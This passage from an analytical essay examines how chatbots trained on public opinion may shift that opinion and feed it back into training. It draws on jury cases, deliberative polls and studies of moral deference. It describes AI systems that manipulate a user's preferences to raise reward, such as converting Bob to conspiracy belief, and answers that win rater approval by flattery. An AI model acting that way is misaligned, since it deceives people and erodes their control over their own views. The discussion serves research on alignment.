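In a further test, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two fell significantly. Because the falls lasted, they think it unlikely that the cause was just users rushing to try the new version. They also doubt that people leaving for rival chatbots could explain the bends, since rivals didn't release models on the same dates. But they admit that other changes over time might be responsible, and that they don't know why diversity fell.

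The switch dates can't rule out another explanation. A new version usually differs from the old one in ability, style and what it refuses to discuss, as well as in its training data, and any of these differences could change what people type. If a new model refused more political requests, for example, users might stop making them even if training on their earlier views had played no part.

The measure also tracks the subjects people raise, not their opinions. A thousand users could all start asking about care homes while disagreeing as much as before about what to do. The WildChat results are a reason to look for a loop in moral views, but they don't show that one exists. An AI company could run a much better test by giving a new version of its model to a random half of its users and surveying both halves about their moral views.

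### What if AI keeps people's views from changing?

AI might instead hold back a change that people would otherwise have made. Suppose nurses and families learn from experience that comforting lies work better than they had thought, and approval of such lies would have risen from 40% to 60% without AI. A chatbot still trained on the old public keeps moving approval towards 40%. If its influence is 0.5, approval reaches only 50%. A survey would record a 10-point rise, but the public would be 10 points below its baseline, which is now 60%, and that gap is also population drift.

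*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a version of this problem mathematically. Each person in the model has a personal AI assistant that learns their values from their past behaviour. As circumstances change, so do the values that suit them best. Users gradually learn from experience, while their assistants pull them back towards the values they used to hold.

If circumstances change at a steady speed, and we leave out the influence of friends, the distances settle at

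user's lag behind the best values = speed × (a + λ)/(λw)

gap between user and assistant = speed × 1/λ

where a is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it learns about its user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With the model's default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence lags by 20 times the speed of change, or 20 time steps. Raising the influence to 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps. The gap between user and assistant stays at 10 steps in both cases.

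Agreement therefore hides the lag. Users in the model stop relying on an assistant if it misjudges their views by too much, but that error hasn't grown. At the default speed and sensitivity, the formula gives users a 99.8% chance of using the assistant at either level of influence. The paper calls this a trust trap. Flattery could make the trap harder to escape by hiding the error that remains.

The lag can spread to the rest of society when institutions follow public opinion. In an extended version of the model, the best values depend partly on what people already believe, because laws and customs adapt to those beliefs. If institutions adapt as quickly as individuals learn, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure when assistants have no influence, and at a third of that speed when their influence is 0.1. The paper calls this double stagnation, because people hold back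 their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The paper assumes that each user has a personal assistant that learns from that user alone, whereas a company that trains one chatbot on a pool of raters gives everyone roughly the same advice. More importantly, the paper also assumes that a best set of values exists at every moment, and it treats movement towards that set as progress. On a disputed moral question, nobody can measure the distance to such a target. The paper notes that change can be harmful, as when respect for human rights erodes, and that an assistant anchored to older values might then protect people, but the equations would still count that protection as lag.

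The two mathematical models also seem to have opposite implications for how often to retrain. Acemoglu and colleagues find that fast updating makes AI less reliably helpful, while in the personal-assistant model it helps people keep up with changing circumstances. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the 40-step lag would fall to 24. If it never updated, as when a company keeps an earlier public's views as its target, the lag would grow for as long as circumstances kept changing.

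The difference comes from where people get their information. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people receive one piece of evidence at the start and then hear only from each other and the AI, so frequent retraining repeats what they already believe. In the other model, users learn something new at every step, and an assistant that is retrained slowly keeps repeating what they used to think. Frequent retraining is therefore easier to defend when families and nurses are learning from the people they care for than when most of what they hear about dementia comes from a chatbot.

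## When should the views of a changed public still guide AI training?

In the earlier example, 57% of the public approved of going along with the false belief of a person with dementia, but only 40% would have approved without AI. The raters were within a point of the public, so the company had measured current opinion correctly. It still has to decide whether a public whose views AI has changed is fit to judge the question. Two cases from outside AI suggest that a group's fitness to judge is a separate issue from how closely it matches its community. One group matched its community but was unfit to judge, while another arguably became fitter as it grew less like its community.

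### A jury that matched its community

In February 1961 a man robbed a bank in Lake Charles, Louisiana, kidnapped three employees and killed one of them. The police arrested Wilbert Rideau a few hours later. The next morning he confessed on film as the sheriff questioned him without a lawyer present. A local television station showed the 20-minute film three times, to estimated audiences of 24,000, 53,000 and 29,000, in a parish of about 150,000 people. The judge refused to move the trial, which ended in a death sentence.

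Three of the twelve jurors had seen the film of Rideau's confession. The largest audience for any of its three broadcasts was 35% of the parish, equivalent to about four jurors in twelve, so the jury was roughly typical in this respect. In *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction anyway. The majority held that the broadcasts had in effect been Rideau's trial, and that he was entitled to a jury from a community that had not seen them. The ruling did not depend on the confession being false, or on whose idea the film had been. A more representative jury from the parish would not have helped, because the parish itself had been exposed to the broadcasts.

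Justice Clark, one of two dissenters, objected that nobody had shown any effect on the trial, since the three jurors had testified that they could set aside what they had seen. He contrasted the case with *Irvin v. Dowd*, in which almost 90% of the prospective jurors questioned on the point already had some opinion about the defendant's guilt, and eight of the twelve who served thought him guilty. A company could similarly argue that its raters' having talked to a chatbot doesn't prove that they can't judge for themselves.

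The court was less willing to presume prejudice in 2010, when the former Enron executive Jeffrey Skilling challenged his trial in Houston. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a juror's impartiality "does not require ignorance", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court rules that Enron exec got fair trial*. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* lists the court's reasons, including the size of the city, the time since Enron's collapse and the jury's decision to acquit Skilling on some counts. The acquittals also suggest a way to check raters. If people who take a chatbot's advice still reject it on some questions, they are probably doing some of the judging themselves.

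The comparison with a jury trial has limits. Jurors must decide on the evidence they hear in court, but nobody forms moral views that way, and a person whom no one had ever influenced would have no moral education. Louisiana could also have held the trial in another parish, but if most adults everywhere have had similar advice from similar chatbots, researchers can't find an unaffected public by looking elsewhere.

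### An assembly that stopped matching

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers ask for their views before and after. In 2011, participants in one of these polls considered whether Japan should move to individually funded pensions. Their support fell from 69% to 29% once they had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. Support among the wider public was still close to 70% in ordinary polls.

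By the end of the weekend, the group had become a bad sample of Japanese opinion. Fishkin thinks this is a reason to give its views more weight, because they now represent what the public would think under good conditions for thinking. He compares this to preferring a jury's vote after the trial to its vote before.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that the assembly can't be both a mirror of the people and a filter that improves their opinions. Random selection makes the participants resemble the public, but after studying an issue for days they are more like experts on it than like their neighbours. If the participants' conclusions carry weight because they are better informed, Lafont sees no special reason to choose them by lot. A country could add foreigners, or exclude people with a bias, as courts do when they select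 jurors. Nor can the conclusions carry weight as the people's own, because the people think something else.

Lafont adds that a citizen who didn't take part can't assume she would have joined the majority. In Japan, 29% of the participants still wanted funded pensions after hearing the same arguments. Letting the assembly decide would require what Lafont calls blind deference from everyone outside it.

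Fishkin replies that it needn't be blind, because the assembly can publish its reasons. He also points out that most people take no part in ordinary polls either, and he would eventually like nearly everyone to deliberate, on a paid national holiday. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that citizens at large saw a decision as fairer, and accepted an unwelcome one more readily, if such an assembly had been involved, though mostly when the final decision followed its advice. This shows that the public may tolerate such assemblies, but not that the assemblies have a right to decide. Lafont answers that a citizen who checks the published reasons and agrees with them is trusting her own judgment, which the assembly has only helped her to form. Lafont would use assemblies to start a public debate that the public would then settle.

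Lafont's objection doesn't apply to a public that has changed as a whole. When 57% of adults approve of comforting lies, that is the majority view of the actual people, and nobody has to defer to a better-informed sample. The objection is a bigger problem for the baseline, the public as it would have been without AI. Lafont asks whether "the counterfactual or the actual people should rule", and the baseline public is just as counterfactual as one that has deliberated, so a company that trained on its views would be speaking for people who don't exist.

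She would not approve of every way a public might change, though. AI advice could present only one side, like the case the people of Lake Charles saw with no defence, or it could give people competing arguments and time to question them, as the participants in Japan had.

### Why accept the new views?

A woman who used to think it wrong to lie to her father might, after talking to a chatbot, come to think it kind. The new view would still be hers, and she would defend it to her brother and act on it when her father next asks for his wife. Everyone's moral views have causes, most of which they didn't choose, such as their parents, school and religion. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a view, the baseline would be disqualified too, because the views of the 60% who would not have approved in a world without AI would also have had outside causes.

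People also generally accept that books, teachers and campaigns can legitimately change a public's mind. When American views on gay marriage changed, pollsters did not limit their samples to people who had missed the news coverage. The claim that a conversation with a chatbot is a less legitimate influence than a television drama or a sermon needs an argument.

If the company won't train on the view that 57% of adults hold, it has to choose another view itself, overruling a majority based on its own theory about whose opinions count. It would probably apply that theory unevenly, because its staff would see changes they liked as learning and changes they disliked as manipulation. It would also be in the odd position of telling its customers that using its product had made their views unsuitable for guiding its training.

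Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that even if the stronger side in a political dispute is convinced that the weaker side is entirely wrong, it owes them a justification that engages with the views they actually hold. In science people can drop a discredited view, but in politics they are imposing rules on others who have an equal right to make them. A chatbot's training isn't a law, and people can stop using the chatbot. But if a company decides on its own how half of a country's adults will receive moral advice, it seems to have some duty to answer to their present views.

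### Why distrust them?

The comparison with books and teachers is weakest where the influence is hidden. Someone reading a newspaper column knows that the writer has an opinion. But a man who asks a chatbot to help him write to his sister about their mother's care may get a draft written as if comforting lies were acceptable. He didn't ask whether they were, so he may not notice that he has received moral advice.

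Teachers and authors also disagree with one another, so their audiences can compare views. If a popular chatbot leaned towards comforting lies, it would lean the same way with nearly all its users, and two friends who compared its advice to each of them would take the match as confirmation. The chatbot could have this effect without being any more persuasive than a priest, as long as it replaced many priests who would have disagreed with one another.

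The company that provides the AI advice may also profit from the change in views. Suppose a company sells AI companions, and its chatbot reassures people that it's acceptable to leave a parent with dementia talking to one all afternoon. The company would profit from that reassurance, and if it then trained on the views of the reassured public, it could truthfully report that it was following their values. Keeping whichever version of the chatbot people used most would be enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the company intended it. Courts don't let a judge hear a case in which she has a financial stake, however honest she is, and a company might reasonably apply a similar rule to views that its own product has shaped in its favour.

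People can also adapt their preferences to what they can get, even when no one persuades them. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from learning. A woman who moves to the city and comes to prefer it after living there has learned something she'll still know if she moves back. The fox has learned nothing about grapes and would probably want them again if he could reach them.

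Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and inequality. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for years for less pay than men and saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum argued that satisfaction of this kind doesn't make the arrangement just, and proposed judging it by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be. Critics complain that such lists replace the women's own views with a philosopher's. A changed public could make the same complaint about a developer.

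AI could produce adaptive preferences fairly easily. Families who can't find or afford a human carer might come to say that an AI companion is just as good. Elster's test would be to offer them a carer and see whether they still said so.

Each of these objections applies to only some changes of view. Most would not apply to a woman who changed her view after her chatbot told her something true about dementia, which she then checked with her father's nurse. So to use these objections, a company needs a standard that separates legitimate changes from the rest.

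### Must people change their minds for reasons?

A natural standard is that people should have been convinced by reasons they weighed for themselves, not merely by an adviser's recommendation. Philosophers call relying on an adviser in this way moral deference, and many distrust it. For example, it seems odd for a person to think eating meat is wrong only because her priest says so.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested which of the two happens when people take moral advice from AI. In one of the everyday dilemmas they used, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it could sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the generous one.

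In the first study, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. In half of the conditions, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, when one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then read ordinary advice from AdviceAI about a dilemma they had already judged. People who had received useless advice trusted AdviceAI less, but there was no significant difference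 in how much the ordinary advice changed the two groups' judgments.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group got the good reasons from the earlier studies, one got a neutral restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons, and one got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

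| What came with the recommendation | Average shift in answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points more selfish (calculated from the published averages) |
| No reasons | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 6.9 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and resist only when they see a warning sign. The backfire from absurd reasons should be treated with more caution because the researchers had not predicted it. In 2026, Krügel and colleagues also found, independently, that ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing someone was no more persuasive when it included a justification.

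The data don't quite support the conclusion that reasons made no difference. A study of this size could not reliably detect a benefit of about 3 points. The dilemmas were also very simple. Anyone who hears "sell it online" can work out that the reason is the extra $100, so people in the group without reasons may have supplied their own. Reasons might matter more in the dementia case, where few people know how a patient tends to react to the same bad news every day.

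Still, if most AI-caused change is deference, much of it fails this standard, and so does a lot of ordinary moral opinion. People often take the word of a friend who has more experience, and Landes and colleagues accept that trust and reasons can work together. A company that excluded every view its holder couldn't justify would lose much of the baseline along with the AI-caused change.

Good reasons don't guarantee a good process either. GPT-4o wrote four respectable sentences for keeping the promise to the uncle and four for breaking it. A chatbot that always gave people the same one of these two sets would be steering them, even though it gave them reasons.

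### Must they know what influenced them?

A second proposal is that people should be aware of the influence, but most apparently aren't. Participants in the third study largely reported that the AI had not affected their answer. They did so to about the same extent whether they had read good, absurd or no reasons, although the groups' answers had moved in different directions. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants were also unaware of the influence.

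Taken strictly, this standard would rule out nearly every moral view, because people can't describe most of the influences on them. A weaker version would require only that the adviser hide nothing. Companies should probably meet this version anyway, but it protects people less than one might hope. In the first study, people who knew that their advice came from an AI were no less likely to follow it.

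### Must they be able to change back?

Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI could change people's values, links the legitimacy of such a change to self-determination, meaning how actively the person takes part in it and whether she can still correct it afterwards. On this view, a woman who comes to approve of comforting lies should still be able to drop the idea if she sees that it frightens her father. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar ability as central to human control. It defines control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, and counts an inability to change one's goals as a way of losing control.

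Researchers could test this standard without knowing which moral view is correct. They could show people the best case against their new opinion, or new facts about dementia, and measure how many reconsider. If people who got their opinion from a chatbot reconsidered less often than people who got the same opinion elsewhere, that would be a reason for concern.

But a view isn't always better for being easy to change. The fox's contempt for the grapes would vanish as soon as he could reach them, but it was still a bad judgment. A person's certainty that slavery is wrong is no less legitimate because no argument would change it. The test should be whether people would respond to *good* reasons for changing back, and someone has to decide which reasons are good before applying it.

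### Must they approve of the change?

Instead of inspecting the process, a company could ask the people who went through it. It might ask before the change or after.

Asking people to approve a change in their views beforehand is appealing because the chatbot hasn't influenced their answer yet, but it would block some improvements. A man who despises his neighbours' religion wouldn't agree to become more tolerant of them, and his unwillingness is part of the problem. People also can't judge in advance what a new experience, such as becoming a parent, will teach them. A company could instead ask them to approve a process, such as a year of advice from a chatbot that presents both sides, without specifying the outcome.

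Lafont's 2020 essay gives a reason to think that even this isn't enough. She argues that people who freely choose to defer still defer blindly if they have no reason to expect decisions they would endorse on reflection. Citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy merely because they could withdraw their permission later. Someone who agrees to a chatbot's terms of service has given much less permission than those citizens.

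Requiring that people approve of the change afterwards deals with the problem of the intolerant man, who may well be glad that he changed. It also matches how people usually judge their own past, which is from their present views. But this makes approval easy to manufacture, because the influence that changes someone's view can also change the standards by which she judges the change.

Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 people to approve of comforting lies, partly by telling them that their old objection was just squeamishness, and 90 of them later say they are glad they changed. Suppose another chatbot persuades 100 similar people to disapprove, partly by telling them that their old tolerance was just laziness, and 90 of them are also glad. Because people approve equally of both changes, their approval is not evidence of which change was for the better. The company would not discover this if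 it ran only the first chatbot.

The feedback loop makes the problem worse. If the company trains on people's approval, the next chatbot will be better at producing changes that people approve of, whether by helping them think or by flattering them.

Some precautions would make later approval more informative. Researchers could ask people again after several months without the chatbot, and after they have heard the strongest case for their old view from someone who holds it. They could also run the experiment in both directions, as Lyu and colleagues did with their rule-based and outcome-based chatbots, and ask each group whether it endorses the result. If 90% endorsed one change under these conditions and 30% endorsed the other, approval would at least depend on which change people had undergone.

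None of these standards is satisfactory alone, but they fail in different cases, so a company can learn something from using several. It has good reason to respect a change that people understand, can explain, would reconsider if the facts changed, and still endorse after time away from the chatbot, and very little reason to respect one that disappears under the first counterargument and happens to suit the adviser. Many real changes will fall between these two, and the company will have to admit that it is using its own judgment about them.

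### How much do a thousand advised raters know?

If the company consults its raters as a jury, for evidence about what is right, it needs to know how reliable their judgments are, as well as whether people are entitled to have their changed views followed. Shared advice makes the raters' errors correlated. By the earlier formula for the effective number of raters, a correlation of 0.1 means that 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

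With 1,000 independent raters, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a 60 to 40 split would be a clear result. With the equivalent of 10 independent raters, the margin is about 31 points, and the same split could easily be chance. Adding raters would hardly help, because the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation between raters as the pool grows. Even a million of these raters would be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones.

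Raters who rely on a shared source may still be right, because the source may be right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters adopt a chatbot's answer, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the other 700 judge independently.

| How often one rater alone is right | Majority with no chatbot | Majority when 300 follow the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost always right | right about 90% of the time |
| 45% | almost always wrong | right about 90% of the time |

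In both rows the 300 followers decide the outcome, so the majority is right only when the chatbot is. In a very large group of people who are each right 60% of the time on their own, this happens once about one in six follows the chatbot. The chatbot makes the crowd worse if people judge fairly well on their own, but much better if they share a prejudice that makes them right slightly less than half the time.

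A company that sees approval rise from 40% to 57% can't tell which row it is in. If it learns that the rise came from a chatbot, it has less reason to believe the new majority but no more reason to believe the old one. It would do better to examine what the chatbot told people. Researchers can check the claim that a man with dementia grieves afresh each time he hears of his wife's death. If the claim is true and changed many people's minds, the new view rests on better information than the old one did. If the chatbot only repeated that comforting lies are kind, the company has learned little more than what the chatbot recommends.

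### Does it matter whether moral questions have right answers?

All of this assumes that the raters can be wrong. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can easily accept this. They treat raters' judgments as imperfect evidence of what is true, so for them the important question about AI advice is whether it makes those judgments more accurate. A whole public can move towards the truth or away from it, so its agreement doesn't prove that it is right.

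Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this independent kind, but they don't all draw the same conclusion about a changed public. A simple relativist, who thinks an act is right in a society if most of its members approve, would have to say that comforting lies became right there when approval passed 50%. Most anti-realists don't think majority approval is enough. Some think that what is right is whatever people would approve of if they were informed and thinking clearly. On this view, a chatbot that confuses people leads them away from what is right, even though there is no independent moral fact. Others treat moral claims as expressions of attitude, and they can still condemn a change in public opinion, but they do so from their own moral standpoint.

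Lafont's long dispute with Jürgen Habermas falls between these positions. Both connect moral rightness with the agreement people would reach through free discussion. Habermas holds that such agreement constitutes rightness, whereas Lafont holds that it only indicates it, so that even a well-conducted discussion could reach the wrong answer. An agreement that a chatbot produced by concealment would not come from free discussion, so on either view it would do little to establish what is right.

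Realists and most anti-realists therefore have reason to ask how a public came to change its mind. They also disagree with the simple relativist about how many of the 1,000 raters to count. The correlation of 0.1 was between the raters' errors, and if the majority's view is right by definition, raters who share that view because of a chatbot haven't made an error. The relativist can therefore count all 1,000 raters, provided that the public has taken the same advice.

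## Whose views should AI follow once AI has changed them?

A company that doubts a changed public's views still has to train its chatbot on somebody's views. In the dementia example, 57% of today's public approves of going along with the father's false belief, but only 40% did before AI gave anyone advice. Suppose people choose between the two answers in line with those views. A reward model trained on today's public would score the comforting answer about 0.28 higher, while one trained on the earlier public would score the truthful answer about 0.41 higher. The daughter would get opposite advice depending on which public the company chose, even though it had measured both correctly.

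There are at least six targets the company could reasonably choose.

| Possible target | Approval in the example |
|---|---|
| Today's public, surveyed repeatedly | 57% |
| A public from a stated date before AI advice | 40% |
| People who are still unexposed | 40% if they are typical, which they probably aren't |
| An estimate of what today's public would think without AI | 40%, or another figure if views would have changed anyway |
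| A public that has deliberated under stated conditions | unknown until somebody holds the deliberation |
| Only what several of these accept | no majority for either answer in all of them |

### When one person's wishes change

The same problem comes up with a single person, and researchers have analysed that case in more detail. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

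Researchers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add a person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

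In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores a total of 100. Showing him conspiracies scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Converting Bob scores higher whenever the system plans at least three steps ahead.

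Carroll and colleagues judge whether the system influenced Bob by comparing his reward functions with the course they would have taken if the system had always done nothing. They call this course the natural reward evolution. "Natural" here means only "without this system", so it might still include other influences on Bob, such as a brother-in-law who sends him conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired again. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier, natural Bob, so no formula that uses only the scores and how they change can give the answer that seems right in both cases.

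The figures in the dementia example have the same limitation. A rise from 40% to 57% could occur because the public learned how people with dementia grieve, or because a chatbot flattered the public into agreeing.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. They find cases where each objective leads to bad influence or to a system that does almost nothing. The last column of the table below matches each objective to the nearest of the six public targets.

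| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail | Nearest public target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy | Today's public, surveyed repeatedly |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | Today's public, asked once after the advice |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old views | A public from before AI advice |
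| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on the natural course | An estimate of today's public without AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no departure from the natural course allowed | There may be little left for the system to do | The same estimate, used as a limit |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, as clickbait does | None |
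| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version | A public that has deliberated |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies | Only what several targets accept |

If Bob starts in his natural state, real-time reward and final reward both lead the system to convert him. Most of the other objectives leave him alone, but they also leave Diana on the sofa, because her numbers are identical to his.

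Even an AI whose objective is based on a person's original wishes can change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry, but he comes to hate it and objects to the help his earlier self wanted.

In their view, ordinary RLHF most resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore score well by persuading or flattering the rater.

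Applying these objectives to whole populations extends the paper's analysis. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a changing reward function could represent a group's combined preferences, but they leave the idea for later work. Bob holds one view at a time, whereas a public with 57% approval includes 43% who don't approve, so somebody has to decide how to combine their views before "the public's reward function" means anything. With a population, the views of unexposed people are also a possible target, which Bob's case doesn't allow because researchers have no unexposed Bob to ask.

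### Today's public or an earlier one?

Today's public is the easiest target to measure. A company needs to ask a random sample of adults the same moral questions every year or so and check its raters' answers against theirs. The best argument for this target is that these people hold the views now and will have to live with the advice. They may also have learned something since the last survey. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow later answers when they reflect better-formed preferences, and that it may need to wait if people are still making up their minds.

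The obvious objection is that the company's own product helped shape the survey answers. Surveying more often doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a person's views are locked in, a company that retrains its model may only collect the same views again. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracies in every annual survey.

A company could reply that it will use the surveys to train its chatbot but never reward the chatbot for changing the results. That removes the incentive to convert people, which is the worst part of Bob's case, but views could still drift by accident through the feedback loop. This target is therefore safest on questions where AI seems to have had little effect.

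Following the views of an earlier public avoids the problem because nothing the company does now can change how people answered in, say, 2021. Outsiders can also check a fixed set of old answers, and the company can't quietly update it to suit a new product. But the data have to exist already, and there may be none on comforting lies.

The main objection to following older views is that they go out of date, and a chatbot trained on them can hold people back from changes they would otherwise have made. The adult population also changes. If 8% of adults at any time turned 18 in the previous five years, about a third of adults in 2041 will have been too young for a 2021 survey. A chatbot trained on that survey would give them moral advice based on views that never included their own.

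Someone who thinks AI should follow the public's earlier views might accept a time limit. The old survey is a reasonable check for a few years on a company that claims the public has always agreed with its chatbot, but after a few decades it would be hard to justify using it as a guide to anything except past views.

### Why not ask people who have never used AI?

People who are still unexposed seem to combine the advantages of both. They are alive now and can answer new questions, and chatbots have not influenced their views. To identify them, a company would need a survey with detailed questions about AI use, since someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have talked to an assistant on a shopping site.

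But people who don't use chatbots aren't a representative sample of the public. Based on Pew's figures for chatbot use by age and round figures for the size of each age group, people over 65 make up a little under a quarter of American adults but about a third of non-users. Adults under 30 make up a fifth of adults but about 13% of non-users.

Age differences are fairly easy to correct by weighting, but the correction is much harder if the moral view itself affects who uses AI. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people would approve of comforting lies in a world without AI. People who dislike comforting lies may also dislike talking to a machine that imitates a person. If 376 of the 400 approvers take AI advice, but only 474 of the other 600 do, 150 people remain unexposed, and only 24 of them approve. Estimating the baseline from this group would give 16%, when it is really 40%.

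The possible error grows as the unexposed group shrinks. When 150 of the 1,000 people have taken AI advice, between 250 and 400 of the remaining 850 must be approvers, so their approval rate is between 29% and 47%. When 850 have taken advice, the approval rate among the remaining 150 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The unexposed are therefore most informative while AI advice is rare, which is also when a company needs them least.

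Spillover adds another error. Weighting on more traits may not help much if measured traits explain as little here as they did in the AIMS comparison.

Researchers could create a better unexposed group by paying a random sample of teenagers, or of adults in a place only now getting chatbots, to avoid AI advice for some years. Random selection would remove most of the bias in who avoids AI, provided that people kept to the agreement, but it wouldn't stop spillover. It also wouldn't justify letting 15% of the country decide what advice the other 85% receives, so even a good unexposed group would be more useful as evidence about the baseline than as a substitute for the public.

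### What would today's public think without AI?

A company could instead try to subtract AI's effect on people's views and keep the effects of everything else that has happened. This approach needs the data that is hardest to collect, such as panels that began before chatbots and comparisons between places that got access at different times. It also needs some allowance for spillover.

The estimate has one clear advantage over the old survey. Suppose that experience of caring for people with dementia would have raised approval from 40% to 54% without any AI. The old survey would still show that most people disapprove. The estimate would show that most people would approve even if AI had never advised anyone, and that only 3 points of the 17-point rise are due to AI.

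The estimate would also be very uncertain. If its margin of error were 6 points, a figure of 54% would be compatible with anything from 48% to 60%, so the company couldn't be sure which side had the majority. A critic also couldn't check the estimate by interviewing people, because nobody actually holds the views the public would have had without AI.

"Without AI" is also hard to define. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an option to do nothing, and admit that this can be difficult to define in practice. A company might take it to mean without its own chatbot. Suppose five companies have each caused a fifth of the 17-point drift. Removing any one chatbot lowers approval by 3.4 points, from 57% to about 54%. Each company could then truthfully report that the majority doesn't depend on its product, even though there would be no majority if all five chatbots were removed.

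Subtracting all of AI's influence has the opposite fault, because it removes good influence along with bad. If a chatbot had corrected a common mistake about dementia, the resulting estimate of people's views would include that mistake again.

The company can answer some of this by publishing a range with its assumptions, and by stating whose AI's influence it has subtracted. A rough estimate may also be good enough for some purposes. If the company knows that AI has moved public opinion by 10 to 20 points, it has a reason to be careful, even if it can't decide from that range what to tell the father.

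### A public that has thought it over

The other option is to ask people to consider the question properly now, instead of trying to undo AI's past influence on their views. The company, or preferably someone independent of it, would recruit a random sample and give participants balanced evidence and time to question nurses, families and people in the early stages of dementia. The organizer would have to publish the conditions in advance, including whether participants could consult a chatbot. It would also need a similar group that didn't deliberate, to show how much deliberation had changed people's views.

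The best argument for this target is that it tests the new view. If 57% approved at the start and 55% still approve after hearing the best case against comforting lies, AI's part in the original change matters less. If approval falls to 35%, the earlier support was probably shallow. Exposed and unexposed people can both take part, so the company doesn't have to find people AI has never influenced.

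Fishkin and Lafont's dispute about whether such an assembly may speak for everyone else applies here too. A more practical objection is that whoever sets the conditions may be setting the result, because a day with grieving families could easily end in a different majority from a day with philosophers of truth-telling. The reply is to hold several deliberations under different organisers. If five deliberations end with approval between 52% and 58%, the conclusion doesn't seem to depend much on who ran the event. If approval ranges from 30% to 70%, the company has learned that there is no settled considered view to train on.

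In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version of the same basic idea, in which an AI system should aim at people's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a form of privileged reward, since it picks out one idealised version of people as the correct judge. They doubt that anyone could reach the idealised state in practice, so nobody can collect the feedback directly. A developer would have to predict what people would want in that state, and its own moral views would probably affect the prediction. An assembly is a poor substitute for an idealised humanity, but others can observe and repeat it.

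AI could be aligned with procedures for resolving moral disagreement, such as democracy and debate, rather than with particular beliefs about, say, abortion. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe proposed this in a 2022 project that surveyed 1,000 Americans about their moral beliefs and about such procedures. People tended to agree with the procedures.

Their follow-up survey tested how firm this support was. Rewording the answer options made little difference, but support fell when the question stated that the procedure would go against the respondent's own view of abortion, and when the people deciding had different moral or political views. It fell much further when benevolent, highly intelligent AIs made the decisions instead of equally benevolent and intelligent humans.

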